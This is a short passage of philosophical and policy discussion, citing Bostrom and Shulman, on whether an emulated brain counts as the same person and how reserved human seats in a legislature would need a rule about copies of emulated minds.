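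The line between biological humans and digital minds may also blur. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an emulation could count as the survival of the person it came from. Suppose a dying man has his brain emulated and wakes up as a digital mind with all his memories. Reserving seats for biological humans alone would remove him from the human roll and discourage people from using a technology that might save their lives. If emulated people stayed on the roll, he could make a billion copies of himself and outvote the humans the seats were meant to protect, so the reserve would still need a rule about copies.
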